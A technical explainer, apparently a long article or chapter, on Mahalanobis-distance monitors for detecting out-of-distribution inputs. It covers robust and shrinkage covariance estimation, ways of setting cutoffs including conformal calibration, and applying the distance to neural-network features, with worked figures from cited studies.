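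A regularised version of MCD adds shrinkage. It chooses the inputs that minimise the determinant of ρT + (1 − ρ)S_H, where S_H is the covariance matrix of those inputs and T is a fixed invertible matrix. The method sets ρ so that the largest variance is at most 50 times the smallest (Schreurs, Vranckx and colleagues, 2020, *Outlier detection in non-elliptical data by kernel MRCD*). Hubert and colleagues say that it performs well in simulations with 1,000 dimensions.

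Moletta, Welle and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training*, used the ordinary MCD on a robot arm that scoops rice from one bowl to another. A neural network turns camera images and the arm's position into 1,056 features and uses them to choose the next movement. The team fitted MCD to the features of the human demonstrations, then computed distances while the robot worked. In the trial they examined most closely, the distance for a network trained on only 20 demonstrations reached about 160 when the spoon moved outside the target bowl and the robot got stuck. The distances for two better networks started at around 40 and stayed much lower for most of the trial.

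The distance was less informative about the two better networks. They had similar distances, although one moved 49.2 grams of rice per trial on average and the other 41.0. Both distances also peaked near the end, probably because the robot stopped abruptly and shook the camera.

There may have been too little data for MCD. Five observations per feature would mean more than 5,280 observations. The largest set of demonstrations lasted 869 seconds, so reaching that total would require more than six observations a second. Successive observations are also nearly alike, so they hold less information than the same number of independent ones.

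### When one ellipsoid is the wrong shape

More data and robust estimation don't help if the training data don't form a single cloud. Suppose the data lie evenly on a ring of radius 1. The mean is at the centre and each coordinate has a variance of ½, so d² = 2r² at radius r. Every training input has a distance of 1.41 and the empty centre has a distance of 0, so any cutoff that accepts the training data also accepts the centre.

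When the training data form two clusters, as with the day and night images, the overall mean falls in the empty space between them. The overall standard deviation is also much larger than that of either cluster, so the monitor can accept inputs far outside both. For example, if two clusters of equal size are centered at −5 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1, the overall standard deviation is 5.1. A value of 10 is less than two overall standard deviations from the mean, even though it is five cluster standard deviations from the center of the nearest cluster.

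Features that can only be 0 or 1 cause other errors. If a landing light is on in 1 per cent of the training images, any image with the light on has a distance of at least 9.95, even if it is otherwise normal. MCD makes this worse because it can choose a subset in which the light is always off. The covariance matrix of that subset has a determinant of zero, the lowest possible, and therefore no inverse. *A unified approach to outlier identification for mixed-type continuous/ordinal data* (2026) notes that MCD assumes a distribution with one peak and elliptical contours, which such features don't have.

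One solution is to fit several Gaussians and use the distance to the nearest. Two Gaussians solve the two-cluster example, since 0 and 10 are then both five standard deviations from the nearest mean. Neural-network monitors often use one Gaussian per class. But each extra covariance matrix adds p(p + 1)/2 entries to estimate. More general mixtures have worked on small problems, but Müller and Hein (2025) report in *Mahalanobis++* that nobody has yet adapted them successfully to existing networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

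Another option is to transform the features. If an engineer replaces the ring's two coordinates with the radius, and the radius has a standard deviation of 0.05, the centre is 20 standard deviations from the mean. But the engineer has to know the shape beforehand. Schreurs and colleagues avoid this requirement by using a *kernel*, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs and implicitly defines a nonlinear transformation. They then run the regularised MCD on the transformed data. The method needs a table of similarities between all pairs of training inputs, which has 2.5 billion entries for 50,000 inputs.

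The last option is to stop modelling the data as an ellipsoid and compare an input with its nearest training inputs. A nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the closest training input, or to the k-th closest. The *local outlier factor* also accounts for the density around those neighbours. It defines the density at a point as the inverse of the average distance to its k nearest neighbours, but replaces each distance with that neighbour's own distance to its k-th neighbour if the latter is larger. The score is the average density at the neighbours divided by the density at the point, so it is about 1 inside a cluster and larger outside.

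With 1,000 evenly spaced inputs on the ring and k = 20, the score is 1 on the ring and about 16 at the centre. The method has to store the training data and search it each time it scores a new input. It usually uses Euclidean distance, so the choice of units matters again.

### Two critical studies

In *Why Out-of-distribution Detection in CNNs Does Not Like Mahalanobis*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2021) proposed replacing the Mahalanobis distance with the local outlier factor in image-recognition networks. They simulated two Gaussian classes with 1,000 training inputs each and a third, out-of-distribution group. With 1,000 features, the AUC of the Mahalanobis distance fell to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, while that of the local outlier factor stayed above 80 per cent.

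The results on real images were much closer. Szyc and colleagues compared their method with an established method that combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers of a network. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the out-of-distribution inputs were photographs from the 100 other classes of CIFAR-100. The AUC was 90.5 per cent with the Mahalanobis distance and 92.4 per cent with the local outlier factor. In a similar test on ImageNet, the AUCs were 93.7 and 94.2 per cent for one network and about 98.1 per cent for both methods on another. They did not report how much the results varied between runs.

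The follow-up by Maciejewski and colleagues attributed the simulated failure to a shortage of data. With 2,000 features and 5,000 training inputs, new in-distribution inputs had distances of almost 62, so out-of-distribution inputs were recognisable only above 62. With 20,000 training inputs, that threshold fell to 50. In a repeat of the earlier simulation with 2,000 features, the Mahalanobis distance again did no better than guessing when each class had 1,000 inputs, but it performed nearly as well as the local outlier factor when each class had 10,000.

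These simulations are close to the worst case for Mahalanobis distance. The features were uncorrelated and had equal variances, so estimating a covariance matrix could only add noise. When Maciejewski and colleagues correlated 1,000 of the 2,000 features in the training data but not in the out-of-distribution data, their measure of the separation between the two groups rose from 95 to 1,278. The results that were no better than guessing also came from samples too small for the estimated covariance matrix to have an inverse. Shrinkage helps most with such samples, but neither study tried it.

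On real images Maciejewski and colleagues found no method that was always best. These are the AUCs, in per cent, for a network with 2,048 features trained on CIFAR-10. The first four columns measure the distance to the nearest class mean:

| Out-of-distribution images | Ordinary distance | Diagonal | One shared covariance | One covariance per class | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
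| Random noise | 98.8 | 94.6 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 |
| House numbers | 93.0 | 86.6 | 91.1 | 89.3 | 93.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.4 | 86.3 | 78.2 | 85.9 | 87.2 |

The ranking varied by network. For one trained on CIFAR-100, the diagonal covariance matrix scored highest at detecting house numbers (85.9 per cent) and Euclidean distance scored lowest (75.2 per cent).

In the bottom row of the table, the shared covariance matrix did almost 8 points worse than the matrices for single classes, probably because one ellipsoid shape did not fit all ten classes. A shortage of data doesn't explain the gap, since the shared matrix was estimated from 50,000 images and each single-class matrix from 5,000.

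Later work on larger networks supports this. Müller and Hein studied a network with 1,024 features and more than a million training images, which should be enough to estimate the mean and covariance well. With the cutoff set to accept 95 per cent of in-distribution images, the Mahalanobis distance test still accepted 58.2 per cent of the images in NINCO, an out-of-distribution set. They found that the feature vectors varied far more in length than Gaussians with a shared covariance would allow. Dividing each vector by its length before estimating the mean and covariance reduced the share accepted to 31.3 per cent.

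That correction also widens the Mahalanobis distance's lead over a nearest-neighbour score. Averaged over 44 networks and five sets of out-of-distribution images, the nearest-neighbour score let through 48.9 per cent of the out-of-distribution images, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance 42.5 per cent and the corrected version 34.9 per cent. This is only indirect evidence against the replacement that Szyc and colleagues proposed, the local outlier factor, because that is a different neighbour-based score.

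## How is a cutoff set from training-set quantiles?

Engineers most often take a monitor's cutoff from the training data. The procedure has five steps:

1. Estimate the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ from the training inputs.
2. Compute the distance of every training input from μ.
3. Sort these distances from smallest to largest.
4. Choose a quantile, such as 99 per cent, and take the distance at that position as the cutoff. With 5,000 training inputs it is the 4,950th distance.
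5. In operation, reject any input whose distance is larger.

A cutoff at the 99 per cent quantile rejects 1 per cent of the training inputs by construction, here 50 of 5,000, even if all of them are good. If new in-distribution inputs have the same spread of distances, the monitor will falsely reject about 1 per cent of those too. For a camera that delivers 15 frames a second, that is about one frame every seven seconds.

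The quantile does not determine what share of out-of-distribution inputs the monitor catches, because it is calculated only from training inputs. If the engine's standardised speed and fuel flow are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9, the 99 per cent cutoff on d² is 9.21. The monitor then rejects 79 per cent of readings when the fuel-flow sensor sticks at two standard deviations below average, but only 19 per cent when it sticks at the average, because average fuel flow is plausible whenever the speed is near average.

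The quantile also does not determine what share of the rejections are false. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is out-of-distribution and the monitor catches 90 per cent of these. Out of 100,000 inputs, it correctly rejects 90 and falsely rejects 999, which is 1 per cent of the 99,900 in-distribution inputs, so 92 per cent of its rejections are false.

### A case from a clinical laboratory

*Assessing Model Applicability*, an online tutorial for clinical laboratories, applies the procedure to a common blood panel that includes sodium, potassium, calcium and glucose. Its R code estimates the mean and covariance from the training panels, computes each panel's distance and sets the cutoff at the 99.9 per cent quantile, so one training panel in 1,000 lies beyond it.

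The tutorial shows the most distant panel from a second dataset. Its sodium is 83 (normal is about 140) and its glucose is 1,500 (normal is about 100). Its potassium and calcium are also far too low, which could happen if a glucose drip had diluted the sample. Rejecting this panel is clearly right, but separate limits on sodium and glucose would also have rejected it.

The printed code contains a mistake. It passes the ordinary covariance matrix to R's distance function but sets the option "inverted" to true, which, according to R Documentation's *Mahalanobis Distance*, means that the matrix is already the inverse. The function therefore skips the inversion and computes (x − μ)ᵀΣ(x − μ), which multiplies by the variances where it should divide by them. For the engine, this formula gives 15.2 at the normal reading (2, 2) and 0.8 at the faulty reading (2, −2), but the correct values of d² are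 4.2 and 80. The mistake would be harmless only if the tutorial's preprocessing had already made the features uncorrelated with a variance of 1, since Σ would then be its own inverse. Deleting the option corrects the code.

A cutoff at the 99.9 per cent quantile rejects 1 training panel in 1,000 even if the score is wrong or a random number, so this rejection rate can't be used to check the score.

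### Cutoffs from the chi-square distribution

If the features are jointly Gaussian and the engineer knows the true μ and Σ, they can calculate the cutoff without sorting any distances. For two features, the share of inputs with a squared distance above d² is e^(−d²/2), and setting this to 0.01 gives d² = −2 ln 0.01 = 9.21. For p features, the cutoff on d² is the 99 per cent quantile of the chi-square distribution with p degrees of freedom, which is 13.3 for four features, 23.2 for ten and 76.2 for fifty.

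The cutoff rises with the number of features, p, because the average of d² is p. The usual three-standard-deviation limit for a single feature is therefore too low when there are many. With ten Gaussian features, 53 per cent of in-distribution inputs have a distance above 3.

Some users convert the distance to a probability and set more than one cutoff. *On point estimation of the abnormality of a Mahalanobis index* describes chemists who identify raw materials by the infrared light the materials reflect. They treated a sample as not belonging to a class if its chi-square probability was below 1 per cent, as an outlier if it was between 1 and 5 per cent, and as a member if it was above 5 per cent.

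The conversion is easy to get wrong. In *Mahalanobis distances and ecological niche modelling*, Etherington (2019) traced one error to the paper that introduced the method to ecology, and found it repeated in later papers and popular software. A simple mistake is to compare d, instead of d², with a cutoff meant for d². R's function returns d², but comparing d with a cutoff of 9.21 would accept inputs with a d² of up to about 85.

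### Heavy tails

Many features take extreme values more often than a Gaussian with the same covariance would. Student's t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom is a standard model of such heavy tails. It puts 1 value in 280 more than four standard deviations from the mean, compared with 1 in 16,000 for a Gaussian. With two features that jointly follow this distribution, the share of inputs beyond d² is (1 + d²/3)^(−5/2) instead of e^(−d²/2), and the chi-square cutoff rejects too many of them:

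| | 2 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square cutoff on d² for 1% false rejections | 9.21 | 23.2 |
| Actual false rejections | 3.0% | 7.4% |
| Cutoff that would give 1% | 15.9 | 60.3 |
| Chi-square cutoff on d² for 0.1% false rejections | 13.8 | 29.6 |
| Actual false rejections | 1.3% | 4.6% |

The relative error grows towards the tail. With ten features, the monitor falsely rejects 7 times as many inputs as intended at the first cutoff and 46 times as many at the second. *Bivariate log-symmetric models* (2022) derives the distribution of d² for a family of two-feature distributions and finds the same kind of change. For one member of the family, d² has a chi-square distribution. For another, it is twice an F-distributed variable, which has a longer tail.

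Distances in measured data can be larger than a Gaussian distribution predicts. Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, studied neural networks that predict how strongly a chemical accumulates in living things from five molecular properties. For one network, 95 per cent of the 378 training compounds lay within a distance of 4.03. For five Gaussian features that distance would be 3.33, so a chi-square cutoff would have rejected more than the intended 5 per cent of the compounds. The most distant compound was at 6.61, and only about one in 100,000 Gaussian samples of that size would contain a point that far out.

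A quantile of the training distances avoids this problem because those distances include the heavy tail. Its weakness is that the same inputs are used both to fit the mean and covariance and to set the cutoff.

### Why the fitting data give too low a cutoff

The effect behind masking is present in good data too, since every training input has a smaller distance than it would have had if the engineer had left it out of the fit. Let r be the squared distance of one training input from the mean of the other n − 1, computed with the covariance matrix of those others. Adding the input to the fit changes its squared distance to

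d² = (n − 1)³r / (n[n(n − 2) + (n − 1)r]).

With 200 training inputs, a training input with r = 111 has a d² of 71. A new input in the same place would have a d² of 111.

For Gaussian data, the distributions of both distances have exact formulas. *Assessing and Visualizing Matrix Variate Normality* (2019) gives the one for the n inputs used in the fit:

d² ~ ((n − 1)²/n) · Beta(p/2, (n − p − 1)/2).

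*Partial Sliced Inverse Regression for Quality-Relevant Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring* (2012) gives the one for a new input:

d² ~ [p(n² − 1)/(n(n − p))] · F(p, n − p).

The sign ~ means "has the distribution of". A beta variable lies between 0 and 1, so no training input can have a d² above (n − 1)²/n. An F variable, which is a ratio of two independent averages of squared Gaussian values, has no upper limit. The second formula allows for errors in the estimated mean and covariance matrix.

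With n = 200 and p = 50, the factor in the first formula is 198.0 and the 99 per cent quantile of Beta(25, 74.5) is 0.3585, so the training cutoff on d² is 71.0. The factor in the second formula is 66.67, so a new input exceeds this cutoff if F(50, 150) is greater than 71.0/66.67 = 1.065. This happens for 38 per cent of new in-distribution inputs, so the monitor would reject 38 per cent of them instead of 1 per cent. The second formula gives the correct cutoff, 111.

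The gap closes as the training set grows. These are the figures for 50 Gaussian features:

| Training inputs | 99% training cutoff on d² | New in-distribution inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 71.0 | 38% |
| 500 | 74.1 | 7.0% |
| 1,000 | 75.2 | 2.9% |
| 2,000 | 75.7 | 1.8% |
| 5,000 | 76.0 | 1.3% |
| Unlimited | 76.2 | 1.0% |

The cutoff hardly changes after the first few rows, but the average d² of new inputs falls from 67.6 with 200 training inputs to almost 50 with 5,000.

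A cutoff set from training-set quantiles can reject too many new in-distribution inputs even when the training set is large, if there are also many features. With 2,048 Gaussian features and 50,000 training inputs, a cutoff at the 99th percentile of the training distances would reject about 18.5 per cent of new in-distribution inputs, instead of the intended 1 per cent.

The chi-square cutoff doesn't solve the problem either. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Test for Assessing Multivariate Normality* (2019) repeats a rule of thumb that squared distances within a Gaussian sample behave like chi-square variables once n and n − p are both above 30. The training set of 200 inputs with 50 features easily meets this condition, but the chi-square cutoff of 76.2 rejects about 0.2 per cent of the training inputs and 27 per cent of new ones.

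Engineers who monitor industrial processes have long used both exact formulas to set limits on a chart of d² over time, which dates back to the statistician Harold Hotelling in 1947. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) recommends chi-square limits when the mean and covariance are known, and both beta and F limits when they are estimated. The beta limit is suited to checking the data used in the fit, and the F limit to checking new data.

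*Class Distillation with Mahalanobis Contrast* (2025) tests whether a text belongs to a target class by adding the text to the sample, recomputing the mean and covariance, and comparing the resulting d² with a beta quantile. This test accepts exactly the same inputs as the F cutoff because d² always rises with r in the formula above.

The F cutoff gives 1 per cent false rejections only for Gaussian data and the ordinary sample covariance. Shrinkage or a robust estimator changes the distribution of the distances. Another option is to turn the formula for r around and recover from each training distance what it would have been if that input had been left out:

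r = n²(n − 2)d² / ((n − 1)[(n − 1)² − nd²]).

Setting the cutoff at a quantile of these corrected distances requires no Gaussian assumption or extra data. However, this method has no exact guarantee and requires the ordinary sample covariance.

### A separate calibration set

The general remedy is to take the cutoff from inputs that played no part in the fit. The engineer sets aside a *calibration set* of in-distribution inputs, estimates μ and Σ from the remaining data, and computes the distances of the calibration inputs. If n now stands for the number of calibration inputs and α for the intended rate of false rejections, the cutoff is the k-th smallest of those distances, where

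k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 calibration inputs and α = 1 per cent, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 990.99, so the cutoff is the 991st distance.

The method is a form of *conformal prediction*, which turns any score into a decision with a stated error rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the general theory and applies it to outlier detection. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses the same rank to set an out-of-distribution threshold for robots.

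The guarantee comes from ranking a new in-distribution input and the 1,000 calibration inputs together by distance. If the new input is drawn in the same way as the calibration inputs, it is equally likely to have any of the 1,001 ranks. The monitor rejects it only if its distance is among the ten largest, so the probability of a false rejection is 10/1,001, just under 1 per cent. This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the data, the number of features or how the engineer estimated the covariance.

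Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the guarantee holds even for a useless score, and that the choice of score determines whether the method is useful. The guarantee would therefore hold for the tutorial's wrong formula as well as for the correct one.

The method requires the calibration inputs and the new input to be *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) also allows any score but assumes that ordinary new inputs follow the same distribution as the calibration data.

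Video often violates this condition because successive frames are nearly alike. If an engineer picks calibration frames at random from the same flights as the training frames, most of them will have a near copy in the training set, and the cutoff will be too low for a new flight. Setting aside whole flights avoids this, but 1,000 frames from two flights give much less information about the next flight than 1,000 frames from 1,000 flights would. The guarantee also fails if the season or camera changes, or if the engineer uses the calibration set to choose between features or covariance estimators.

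Faulty inputs in the calibration set usually make the monitor too lenient. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 calibration inputs are faulty and have the largest distances. The 991st distance then belongs to the least extreme faulty input, and the monitor accepts anything up to that distance. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds this pattern in practice, with fewer false rejections than intended and weaker detection. If the faulty inputs have unusually small distances, the monitor instead falsely rejects too many inputs.

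### How far a single calibration set can mislead

The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) stresses that an engineer has only one such set, and that the cutoff from an unlucky set can be wrong for as long as the monitor runs.

They give the exact distribution of the true false-rejection rate, based on earlier work, for any score that varies continuously. Let ℓ be (n + 1)α rounded down. The rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, which for 1,000 calibration inputs and α = 1 per cent is Beta(10, 991). Its standard deviation is 0.31 percentage points. The table has the figures for three sizes of calibration set:

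| Calibration inputs | Distance used as cutoff | Standard deviation of the true rate | Range that holds the true rate 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100th (the largest) | 0.98 points | 0.03% to 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 991st | 0.31 points | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 9,901st | 0.10 points | 0.8% to 1.2% |

The error relative to the intended rate is roughly 1/√(nα), so it depends on how many calibration inputs lie beyond the cutoff. A rate of 0.1 per cent needs ten times as many calibration inputs as a rate of 1 per cent for the same relative precision. With fewer than 99 calibration inputs, the rank for α = 1 per cent is larger than n, so the guarantee doesn't hold for any finite cutoff. For α = 0.1 per cent, the minimum is 999 calibration inputs.

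An engineer who wants a confidence bound on the false-rejection rate, not just a target for its average, can choose a higher rank. With 1,000 calibration inputs, using the 996th distance instead of the 991st gives at least 95 per cent confidence that the true false-rejection rate is at most 1 per cent. The higher cutoff lowers the average rate to 0.5 per cent, but the monitor will also catch fewer out-of-distribution inputs. This bound requires at least 299 calibration inputs, and with exactly 299 the cutoff is the largest distance.

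Every later decision depends on the same calibration set, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, and this matters when an engineer combines many decisions. The first step is usually to convert each distance to a *p-value*:

p = (1 + number of calibration distances at least as large) / (n + 1).

Rejecting inputs with p ≤ α is the same as using the conformal cutoff. To test whether a whole flight is in-distribution, an engineer might combine the p-values of all its frames by Fisher's method, which adds up −2 ln p and compares the total with a chi-square quantile. Bates and colleagues show that this produces too many false alarms even if the frames are independent, because a calibration set with unusually small distances lowers all the p-values together. With three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs, a test designed for a 5 per cent false alarm rate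 has a rate of 20.5 per cent. They derive a correction for this.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the share of false rejections among all rejections, remains valid despite the dependence among the p-values. For a batch of m inputs and a target share q, it finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most iq/m, and rejects the inputs with the i smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that the share of false rejections is then at most q on average. Because the procedure needs a batch, it suits reviewing recorded data better than monitoring a landing in progress. It also needs a large calibration set. With 1,000 calibration inputs, 1,000 new inputs and q = 10 per cent, it rejects either no inputs or at least ten, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001 and iq/m stays below that until i reaches 10. With only 100 calibration inputs, it would reject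 either no inputs or at least 100.

### The largest training distance as a cutoff

Some engineers skip the quantile and use the largest training distance, so that the monitor accepts every training input. Sahigara and colleagues compared this with four other rules, since they found no strict guidance in the literature. They applied each rule to two test sets, 95 compounds split off at random from the original data and 108 from a different source. These are the results for the Mahalanobis distance with the first of their two networks:

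| Rule | Cutoff on d | Rejected out of 95 | Rejected out of 108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training distance | 6.61 | 0 | 0 |
| Three times the average distance | 6.03 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% quantile | 4.03 | 6 | 5 |
| Twice the average distance | 4.02 | 6 | 5 |
| Average plus half a standard deviation | 2.50 | 21 | 27 |

A cutoff at the 95 per cent quantile rejected 6.3 per cent of the first test set, close to the 5 per cent it should reject. Twice the average distance gave nearly the same cutoff, but only because of how these distances were spread. For 50 Gaussian features, the average distance is about 7, and almost no input reaches twice that.

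The largest distance depends on a single input, which could be a mislabelled compound. If the mean and covariance stay fixed, adding training inputs can raise the largest distance but never lower it, so the monitor accepts more distant inputs as data accumulate. A 99 per cent quantile becomes more precise with more data. *SbD4Skin by EosCloud*, a tool that predicts whether chemicals harm the skin, still uses the largest training distance as its cutoff, but with Euclidean distance.

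### Separate cutoffs for classes and operating modes

A single cutoff can meet the target false-rejection rate overall but miss it in every operating mode. Suppose 90 per cent of a camera's inputs come from day flights and 10 per cent from night flights, and the night images are more varied. A cutoff that rejects 0.2 per cent of day images and 8.2 per cent of night images has an overall rate of 1 per cent, but night crews lose the learned component 41 times as often as day crews.

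The engineer can avoid this by calibrating separately for day and night. Angelopoulos and Bates describe versions of conformal prediction that give each group of inputs, or each class, its own guarantee. Separate calibration leaves less data for each mode. If ten modes share 1,000 calibration inputs equally, each has 100, and its true false-rejection rate has a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point around a target of 1 per cent.

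If each class also has its own mean and covariance matrix, reusing the training data to set the cutoff does the most harm in the smallest classes. With 50 Gaussian features, a 99 per cent training quantile would falsely reject 1.3 per cent of new inputs in a class with 5,000 training inputs and 38 per cent in a class with 200. *Model-Based Clustering with Sequential Outlier Identification using the Distribution of Mahalanobis Distances* (2025) uses a separate beta distribution for each cluster, based on the cluster's size.

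The monitor also needs a way to choose the cutoff for each new image. It can get an operating mode such as day or night from a clock, but the image's true class is unknown. If the engineer groups the calibration images by true class and the monitor picks the cutoff by predicted class, the guarantee fails whenever the network mistakes one class for another. Grouping the calibration images by predicted class restores the guarantee, because calibration images and new images are then grouped the same way.

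## How is the distance applied inside a neural network?

The monitor can take its feature vector from a neural network instead of using hand-chosen properties such as DLR's four. The network computes hundreds of numbers from each image before producing its answer, and training has made those numbers depend on what the image shows.

Raw pixels are a poor alternative. A colour frame of 1280 by 960 pixels has about 3.7 million values, so its covariance matrix would have almost 7 trillion distinct entries. A slight camera movement also changes nearly every pixel value, although the scene is the same. Text doesn't have a fixed number of features, because sentences differ in length.

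Researchers usually compute the distance on the output of the network's second-to-last layer, a vector z. In a classifier, the final layer multiplies z by a matrix and adds a constant for each class, and the softmax function turns the results into class probabilities. The vector has 512 entries in the small image network ResNet-18, 2,048 in the larger ResNet-50, and 768 in the transformer ViT-B.

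### One mean per class, one shared covariance

Kimin Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, set out the method that most later work revises. Its core has four steps:

1. Pass every training input through the trained network and record its feature vector zᵢ and its class.
2. Compute a separate mean μ_c for each class c.
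3. Subtract from each feature vector the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all these differences.
4. For a new input, compute the squared distance to every class mean and keep the smallest:

D(z) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

Sharing one covariance matrix among the classes reduces the number of training images needed per class. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, too few for a class's own 2,048 by 2,048 matrix to be invertible, but it has more than a million in total, which is enough for a shared matrix. The method therefore assumes that every class has the same spread and correlations.

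Lee and colleagues added two refinements. The first changes the input slightly before scoring it:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓD).

The gradient ∇ₓD gives how D changes with each pixel, sign(·) keeps only the direction of that change, and ε is a small step size. The new image x′ is therefore slightly closer to the nearest class. The step tends to reduce the distance more for in-distribution inputs than for OOD ones, which widens the gap between them, but it requires an extra backward pass through the network for every input.

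The second refinement is to compute D at several layers and take a weighted sum of the results. Lee and colleagues chose the weights by logistic regression on examples of both in-distribution and abnormal inputs. An engineer has no examples of unforeseen faults, and weights fitted to one kind of fault may work poorly for another.

The method did well on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but other researchers later found it unstable on ImageNet, as Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) recount in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. Its original results are now mainly of historical interest.

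The same approach works for text once a network has turned each sentence into a fixed-length vector, as in the chatbot experiments of Talur and colleagues. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses it to defend software built on language models, where a filter screens prompts before they reach the model. The system treats prompts unlike those in the filter's training data as OOD, because they may be a new kind of attack, and uses them to update the filter.

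### What the benchmark figures measure

Most comparisons of these methods report two figures, the AUROC (another name for the AUC) and the FPR95. The FPR95 is the false-positive rate when the true-positive rate is 95 per cent, and its meaning depends on which group counts as positive.

Papers define FPR95 in two ways. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) counts in-distribution inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the cutoff accepts 95 per cent of in-distribution inputs. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) counts OOD inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs rejected when the cutoff catches 95 per cent of OOD inputs. Lower is better in both cases, but the two figures can differ widely. For example, if the scores are Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for in-distribution inputs and mean 3 and standard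 deviation 2 for OOD inputs, the AUROC is 91 per cent. The FPR95 is then 25 per cent by the first definition and 61 per cent by the second.

Neither AUROC nor FPR95 gives an engineer a cutoff to use in operation. AUROC summarises performance over every possible cutoff. The first kind of FPR95 uses a cutoff that falsely rejects 5 per cent of in-distribution inputs. For a camera at 15 frames a second, that is an average of one false rejection every 1.3 seconds. If a system can tolerate only 1 per cent, the monitor in the example accepts 37 per cent of OOD inputs instead of 25 per cent. The second kind takes its cutoff from the OOD test images, which don't show where to set it for unforeseen faults.

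### Removing what all classes share

In most networks, many features vary in the same way in every class. That variation adds noise to D and can hide a small but important difference. Jie Ren and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, subtract it. Their *relative Mahalanobis distance* is

R(z) = D(z) − (z − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀),

where μ₀ and Σ₀ are the mean and covariance of all the training features, without regard to class.

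A small example shows the cancellation. Two equally common classes have means of −5 and 5 on a feature a and the same mean, 0, on a feature b. Within each class both features have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. Over all the data, a has a variance of 26 and b still has a variance of 1. Then

D = (|a| − 5)² + b²,

R = (|a| − 5)² − a²/26.

R does not contain b². With 100 features like b, D for an ordinary input would include a background term with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 14. An input halfway between the classes adds only 25 to that, so a test based on D would often miss it. A test based on R would not, because the background terms cancel.

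But R does not detect an input that is unusual only in its background features. An input at a = 5 and b = 10 is ten standard deviations from any normal input, yet it has the same R as one at a = 5 and b = 0. The relative distance is therefore suited to detecting OOD inputs that resemble the training data but belong to no known class, and is risky for detecting a broken camera.

*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) compared the two distances with ImageNet as the in-distribution data. The relative distance helped most with networks trained on other image collections and not fine-tuned on ImageNet. Their training put less pressure on them to discard variation unrelated to the ImageNet classes. Among 12 networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, the relative distance was better on seven and worse on five, and both distances had an average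 FPR95 of 37.2 per cent.

### Adjusting the length of the feature vector

*Mahalanobis++*, the method of Müller and Hein, scales each feature vector z to length 1 by dividing it by its length, ‖z‖. This stops large differences in length within a class from inflating the shared covariance matrix.

Suppose the features of one class point roughly along the first axis and those of another along the second. Their lengths average 10 with a standard deviation of 3, and their directions scatter by about 0.1 radian (6 degrees). Nearly all of each class's variance lies along its own axis, but the shared matrix averages the two classes and has a variance of about 5 in both directions. An input of length 10 that points halfway between the classes then has a D of about 12. After normalisation to length 1, its D is about 117. The average D for training inputs is 2 in both cases. The unusual direction raises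 D less without normalisation because the spread in length inflates the shared variance along both axes.

Normalisation discards any information in the vector's length. In the example, a vector of length 3 that points exactly along the first axis has a D of about 10 before normalisation and almost 0 afterwards. Some other OOD scores use the length as evidence.

Janiak and colleagues made the strength of the correction adjustable. They replace z with

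z / ‖z‖^β,

so that a vector of length r gets length r^(1−β). With β = 0 nothing changes, and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. If the longest training vector is four times the length of the shortest, β = 0.5 reduces that ratio to two, while β = −1 increases it to 16. A β above 1 reverses the order, so that the longest vector becomes the shortest. (The paper describes this case as a push towards length 1, which doesn't match its formula.)

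The best β varied with the network and the OOD images, and an engineer without OOD images can't search for it directly. Janiak and colleagues choose β from the training distribution alone, using the product of two quantities that change with β.

- The *local dimension* m measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. If r₁ to r₅₀ are the distances from a feature vector to its 50 nearest neighbours, 1/m is the average of log(r₅₀/rⱼ). They average m over the data.
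- The *spectral slope* s measures how unequal the variances within classes are. They sort the variances along the rotated axes from largest to smallest and fit a straight line to their logarithms.

They compute m|s| for a range of β from −2 to 2 and pick the turning point that differs most from the average of the two ends. The table shows the resulting FPR95 in per cent, averaged over five sets of OOD images. ViT-L and CLIP here are transformers pretrained on larger image collections and then trained on ImageNet.

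| Distance | Average of 12 networks | ViT-L | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest class mean | 37.2 | 25.3 | 33.5 |
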